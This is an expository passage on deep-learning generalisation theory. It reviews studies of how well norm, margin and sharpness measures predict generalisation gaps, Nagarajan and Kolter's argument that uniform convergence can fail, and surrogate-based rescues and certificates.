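A generalisation bound can be correct and still rank networks in nearly the reverse order of their true generalisation gaps. An upper bound only has to lie above the true gap, so bounds that are far too high don't constrain the order of the gaps. The result of Jiang and colleagues is therefore evidence against using the spectral bound to explain generalisation, but it doesn't cast doubt on the bound's proof.

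Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging in Ψ. They argued that a theory is only as strong as its worst prediction, and that an average can hide complete failures. They varied the learning rate, width, depth, dataset and number of training examples, and compared 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs of runs. They trained each setting with ten random seeds. For pairs of settings that differed in one respect, they counted how often a measure predicted the wrong direction of change in the generalisation gap, excluding cases where the gaps differed by no more than the noise.

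Each of the 24 measures was wrong every time for at least one pair of settings. Most measures did predict the effect of more training data, but some Frobenius-norm bounds rose with the number of examples, mostly in shallow, narrow networks. None of the measures predicted the effect of depth well. For width there was little to predict, since only 328 of 4,000 comparisons passed the noise filter. The norm-based measures predicted the effect of the learning rate better than the others did.

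This standard is severe because a measure fails if it reverses even one pair among thousands. A measure that fails is not a universal predictor, but it may still work well over a limited range of settings. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with the support vector machine. When the inputs have few dimensions, the number of dimensions is enough to explain its low error, and when they have many, the margin may explain it. Rescaling the weights changes no prediction, so the norm itself cannot cause the error in either case.

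### The 2026 benchmark

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, applied 40 measures to three convolutional architectures trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the gap on the ordinary test images and on corrupted and slightly perturbed versions of them. As in the earlier study, a positive Ψ means that networks with a larger measure tend to have a larger gap, which is what the theory predicts. The table gives averages over the architectures. The last two columns are for ordinary images and for networks that differ in only one hyperparameter.

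| Measure | Ψ, ordinary images | Ψ, corrupted images | Only weight decay differs | Only learning rate differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.06 | −0.08 | 0.29 | −0.17 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Frobenius distance from the start | −0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 | −0.37 |
| Inverse of the raw margin | 0.05 | 0.19 | −0.22 | 0.36 |
| Norm of all the weights over the margin | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
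| Adaptive sharpness | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.34 |

(Nakai and colleagues label the second row "path norm". They compute it as the sum of the logarithms of the layers' Frobenius norms, which orders networks exactly as the product M in the Frobenius bound does.)

All the correlations on ordinary images are weak, and the best measure has a Ψ of only 0.19. One reason may be that every run lasted 100 epochs, whatever its loss, so the networks differed in how well they fitted the training data. The product of Frobenius norms did best among the norm and margin measures. When two sets of runs differed only in weight decay, its correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.49, which means about three pairs in four were in the right order if there were no ties.

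This is mildly encouraging, because margin theory predicts that weight decay lowers the norms and the error together. But a penalty on the weights lowers the norms by construction and could lower the gap for another reason. The benefit also disappeared on corrupted images, where the product's Ψ was about zero. The inverse margin had little value on ordinary images but a Ψ of 0.19 on corrupted ones.

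Nakai and colleagues also tried using the measures to choose a network. They picked one run from each of 26 sets and checked how close it came to the run with the smallest gap on the shifted images. On a scale where 0 is the best run in the set and 1 the worst, the best sharpness measure scored 0.13, accuracy on held-out ordinary images 0.18 and a random choice 0.39. The uncertainty intervals of the first two overlap, so some held-out data is about as good as the best complexity measure for choosing a model.

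### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that some of the bounds discussed so far get worse with more data, even though all of them have √n or some other power of n in the denominator. They trained fully connected networks with five layers of width 1,024 on MNIST subsets of different sizes, using a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per step. Each run stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. As n grew, the test error fell like n^−0.43, while the two spectral bounds, by Bartlett and colleagues and by Neyshabur and colleagues, grew at least as fast as n^0.68.

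With 16 times as much data, the test error falls to about 30% of its old value, while the bounds grow more than sixfold. Parameter counting also gives a useless bound, but one that shrinks like 1/√n.

Two quantities in the numerators cause the growth. The product of the spectral norms grew about in proportion to n, and the distance from the starting weights at least like n^0.4. If the growth of the product were spread evenly over five layers, each spectral norm would grow like n^0.2. The bounds divide each layer's distance by its spectral norm, which leaves n^0.2, and multiplying this by the product and dividing by √n gives n^(0.2 + 1 − 0.5) = n^0.7, close to the measured rate. (In fact the first layer's norms depended on n the most.)

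Nagarajan and Kolter checked several ways out:

| Change to the experiment | Test error | Spectral bounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | n^−0.43 | n^0.68 |
| Threshold γ set to the median margin | n^−0.43 | n^0.48 |
| 32 examples per step | n^−0.44 | n^−0.23 |
| One hidden layer with 50,000 units | n^−0.35 | n^−0.07 |

Raising the threshold to the median margin makes the bound on test error at least one half, because half the training points then count as failures. The bound still grew with the training set size n, since the median margin rose only like n^0.2. With squared loss, which has a minimum at finite weights, the distance from initialisation and the product of spectral norms still grew at least like n^0.3.

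Another idea is to replace the random start with a reference point closer to where training ends. Nagarajan and Kolter trained from the same start on two independent training sets and measured the distance between the final weights. This distance grew with n about as fast as the distance from the start, so no single reference point can be close to all the trained weights. Even two runs on the same training set, shuffled differently, ended further apart for larger n. Yet every network on the straight line between the final weights of two such runs had about the same test error.

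This suggests why the bounds behave better with larger batches. The gradient from a single example is noisy, and the noise pushes the weights in directions that matter little for the predictions but still add to the norms. Averaging 32 gradients removes much of the noise. At a fixed training set of 16,384 examples, smaller batches slightly lowered the test error but raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude, so the noise seems to improve generalisation and loosen the bounds.

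None of these networks had a weight penalty. In the XOR task, the smallest possible norm can't grow with n, because the same four-unit network fits every training set. But on MNIST the norm could have grown because training doesn't find small-norm solutions, or because larger training sets contain harder examples and need larger weights. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

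### A classifier that defeats uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter asked whether a better norm could make the bounds tight. They considered the smallest class one could use, which contains only the classifiers that the training algorithm outputs on typical datasets. If uniform convergence gives a poor bound even for that class, no norm can do better. They proved that this happens for a simple linear classifier.

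Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, with D much larger than n. The signal part is 2yu, where y = ±1 is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 32/D, so the noise part has squared length about 32. The classifier's weights start at zero. After one gradient step of size 1 to increase the margins, they equal the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

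On a new input, the signal adds 2n × 2 × (1/n) = 4 to the margin, and the noise adds a random number with standard deviation 32√(n/D). With n = 1,000 and D = 1 million, the standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier misclassifies roughly one new input in 25,000. On a training input, the weights also contain a copy of that input's noise, which adds about 32 and brings the margin to about 36.

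Now take the training set, keep the signals and labels, and flip the sign of every noise coordinate. The margin of each point becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every single point wrong. But Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the flipped dataset is exactly as likely as the original one. It is a perfectly ordinary sample on which a nearly perfect classifier has an error of 100%. (This is the kind of bad dataset that Nagarajan's later account of uniform convergence describes.)

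Uniform convergence lets us exclude a fraction δ of all possible datasets, but we must exclude the same datasets for every classifier. If δ is at most 1/4, the original dataset is excluded with probability at most 1/4, and so is its flipped copy. Both therefore remain with probability at least 1/2. The bound must then cover the classifier trained on the original dataset and evaluated on the flipped copy, where its error differs from its test error by nearly 1. The theorem is that, for D somewhat larger than n ln n, the classifier's true generalisation gap is at most ε while the best two-sided uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − ε.

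The ordinary margin bound fails here too. The weights have length about 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the margin is 36, so the complexity term 2rB/(γ√n) is about 1.9 for every n.

For networks, Nagarajan and Kolter gave an experiment instead of a proof. The network had two layers and 100,000 ReLU units, and the two classes were spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell like 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which again gives a dataset with the original distribution. The network misclassified all of the moved points, even when there were 60,000. They conjecture that SGD generally finds a decision boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny fluctuations near the training points. These fluctuations rarely affect new inputs, but they make uniform convergence fail.

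The argument does not apply to bounds that only limit how far the test error can exceed the training error, which is all a guarantee needs to do. On the flipped dataset the training error is far above the test error, so it does not violate such a bound. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but point out that existing techniques limit the difference in both directions. They also show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which look one-sided, are nearly vacuous in their examples.

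They add that uniform convergence may still work when training uses explicit regularisation such as weight decay. The separation between networks and kernels relies on explicit regularisation. However, uniform convergence would still fail in the linear example if a weight penalty were added. The noise parts of the training inputs are almost orthogonal and equally long, so by symmetry a penalised classifier gives all of them nearly equal weight and points in almost the same direction as an unpenalised one.

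The theorem of Nagarajan and Kolter doesn't rule out the XOR guarantee, which is itself a proven uniform convergence bound. That guarantee becomes useful once there are many more examples than noise coordinates. In their linear example, the noise coordinates always outnumber the examples, so the classifier can memorise each training point through its noise. The theorem therefore shows that uniform convergence can fail, not that it always does. It doesn't establish which case a trained image classifier is closer to, although the growing norms on MNIST suggest the one where uniform convergence fails.

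### Rescuing uniform convergence

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that one can apply the method to a different predictor. They compare the trained predictor with a surrogate, a second predictor that behaves similarly but belongs to a simpler class. The gap of the trained predictor is then the sum of three parts:

(test error of trained − test error of surrogate) + (gap of surrogate) + (training error of surrogate − training error of trained)

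Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle part. The surrogate may fit the training data worse than the trained predictor, but its generalisation gap is smaller.

Negrea and colleagues' main example is linear regression with noisy labels and more features than examples. They consider the smallest-norm solution that fits every label exactly. Its training error is zero and its test error is at least the noise level, so the gap between the two is at least the noise level. They proved that any uniform bound for a class that usually contains this solution must stay above 1.5 times the noise level, however large the number of examples, n, is. The true gap can approach the noise level under conditions that Bartlett and others had worked out, which roughly require that the inputs vary strongly in few directions compared with n, and weakly in far more than n.

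The surrogate is the smallest-norm solution for the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. It depends on the data in a much simpler way, and uniform convergence holds for it under the same conditions. Separate calculations for Gaussian data handle the other two parts. Nobody can compute this surrogate in practice, because the noise can't be removed from real labels, but the proof only needs it to be defined. For an example modelled on the one by Nagarajan and Kolter, the surrogate is instead a classifier retrained on data with part of its randomness drawn afresh.

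In their reply, Negrea and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses uniform convergence to explain only part of generalisation. The rest needs a separate argument for each problem, and they have none for deep networks.

Another reply keeps the original predictor but proves a bound over a smaller set of predictors. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) confirms that, in a high-dimensional regression task, bounds that use only the norm of the predictor can't show any learning, and no ordinary uniform bound can show that the error approaches the noise level. The paper then proves a uniform bound for only the low-norm predictors that fit the training data exactly, and this bound is tight enough to give the correct limit, the noise level.

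Restricting the bound to predictors with zero training error avoids the problem of the flipped datasets. A classifier trained on one dataset gets its flipped copy wrong, so the bound no longer has to cover that classifier on that copy. With training error fixed at zero, the bound only has to limit how far test error exceeds training error. This is close to the one-sided bound that the theorem of Nagarajan and Kolter leaves open.

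Koehler and colleagues extended this in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) to any class of linear predictors with Gaussian inputs. Their bound uses the Gaussian width of the class, a version of Rademacher complexity with Gaussian numbers in place of random signs. For predictors of length at most r, the bound is r²B²/n up to smaller terms, where B² is the average squared length of an input. This is the square of the familiar rB/√n, with a constant of 1. The constant matters because a bound twice as large would only show that the error ends up within twice the noise level.

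The bound recovers the known conditions under which the smallest-norm solution predicts as well as possible. It also covers solutions with the smallest sum of absolute weights. *Optimistic Rates* (2021) gives one bound that holds simultaneously for predictors with different norms and training errors, so the predictor no longer has to fit the data exactly.

These results answer the strongest form of the objection to this method, that no such argument could explain a predictor that fits noisy labels. Their constants are sharp, but they apply to linear models and mostly to Gaussian data. Extending them to ReLU networks would require the right constant for a product of layers, where the known bounds are loose by many orders of magnitude.

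### Guarantees through a simpler network

Surrogates can also give numerical generalisation bounds for an ordinary trained network without changing it or its training, as in *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026). The paper rates norm-based bounds as computable and free of assumptions about the network, but vacuous. Other methods, such as PAC-Bayes bounds, give useful numbers but usually apply only to a modified network, for example one with noise added to its weights.

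Bazinet and colleagues train a second, simpler model that comes with a good guarantee of its own, and then measure how often the two models disagree. If the original network gets an input wrong, then either the simpler model gets it wrong too or the two give different answers. So

error of the network ≤ error of the simpler model + probability that they disagree

Estimating the disagreement takes fresh inputs but no labels. For example, suppose the simpler model has a guaranteed error of at most 10%, and the two models disagree on 4% of 5,000 fresh inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true disagreement rate is below 6.2% with probability at least 99%, and the original network's error is then below 16.2%. This bound doesn't depend on the original network's size or norms, so the network can be as large as we like.

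Sample compression is one of several theories that can provide the guarantee for the simpler model. It applies when a small part of the training set is enough to reconstruct the model. The remaining training examples then act almost like test data, with a correction for having chosen which examples to keep. With the formula Bazinet and colleagues use, a model that depends on 100 of 50,000 examples has a test error at most 8.6 percentage points above its error on the other 49,900, with probability at least 99%. If it depends on 1,000 examples, the limit rises to 22 points.

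They applied the approach to a convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and two language models (DistilBERT and GPT-2) that classify Amazon reviews. The certificates were much stronger than norm-based ones and were non-vacuous, which norm-based bounds for deep networks have so far not been.

Certificates are less useful as explanations. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the simplest certificate, the error on a held-out test set, is very accurate but shows almost nothing about why the network generalises. A certificate through a surrogate explains somewhat more, because it shows that a model simple enough to have its own guarantee makes nearly the same predictions. But it doesn't explain why training found a network that such a simple model can approximate so closely, and it can't be used to predict how the error would change with more data or greater width.

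Other recent work tries to build the training algorithm into the complexity measure. *Learning in the Right Directions* (Rana, Das and colleagues, 2026) defines a Rademacher complexity for the set of updates that an optimiser such as SGD or Adam can make from one batch. But its theorem bounds how much a single update lowers the loss, not the generalisation gap of the trained network.
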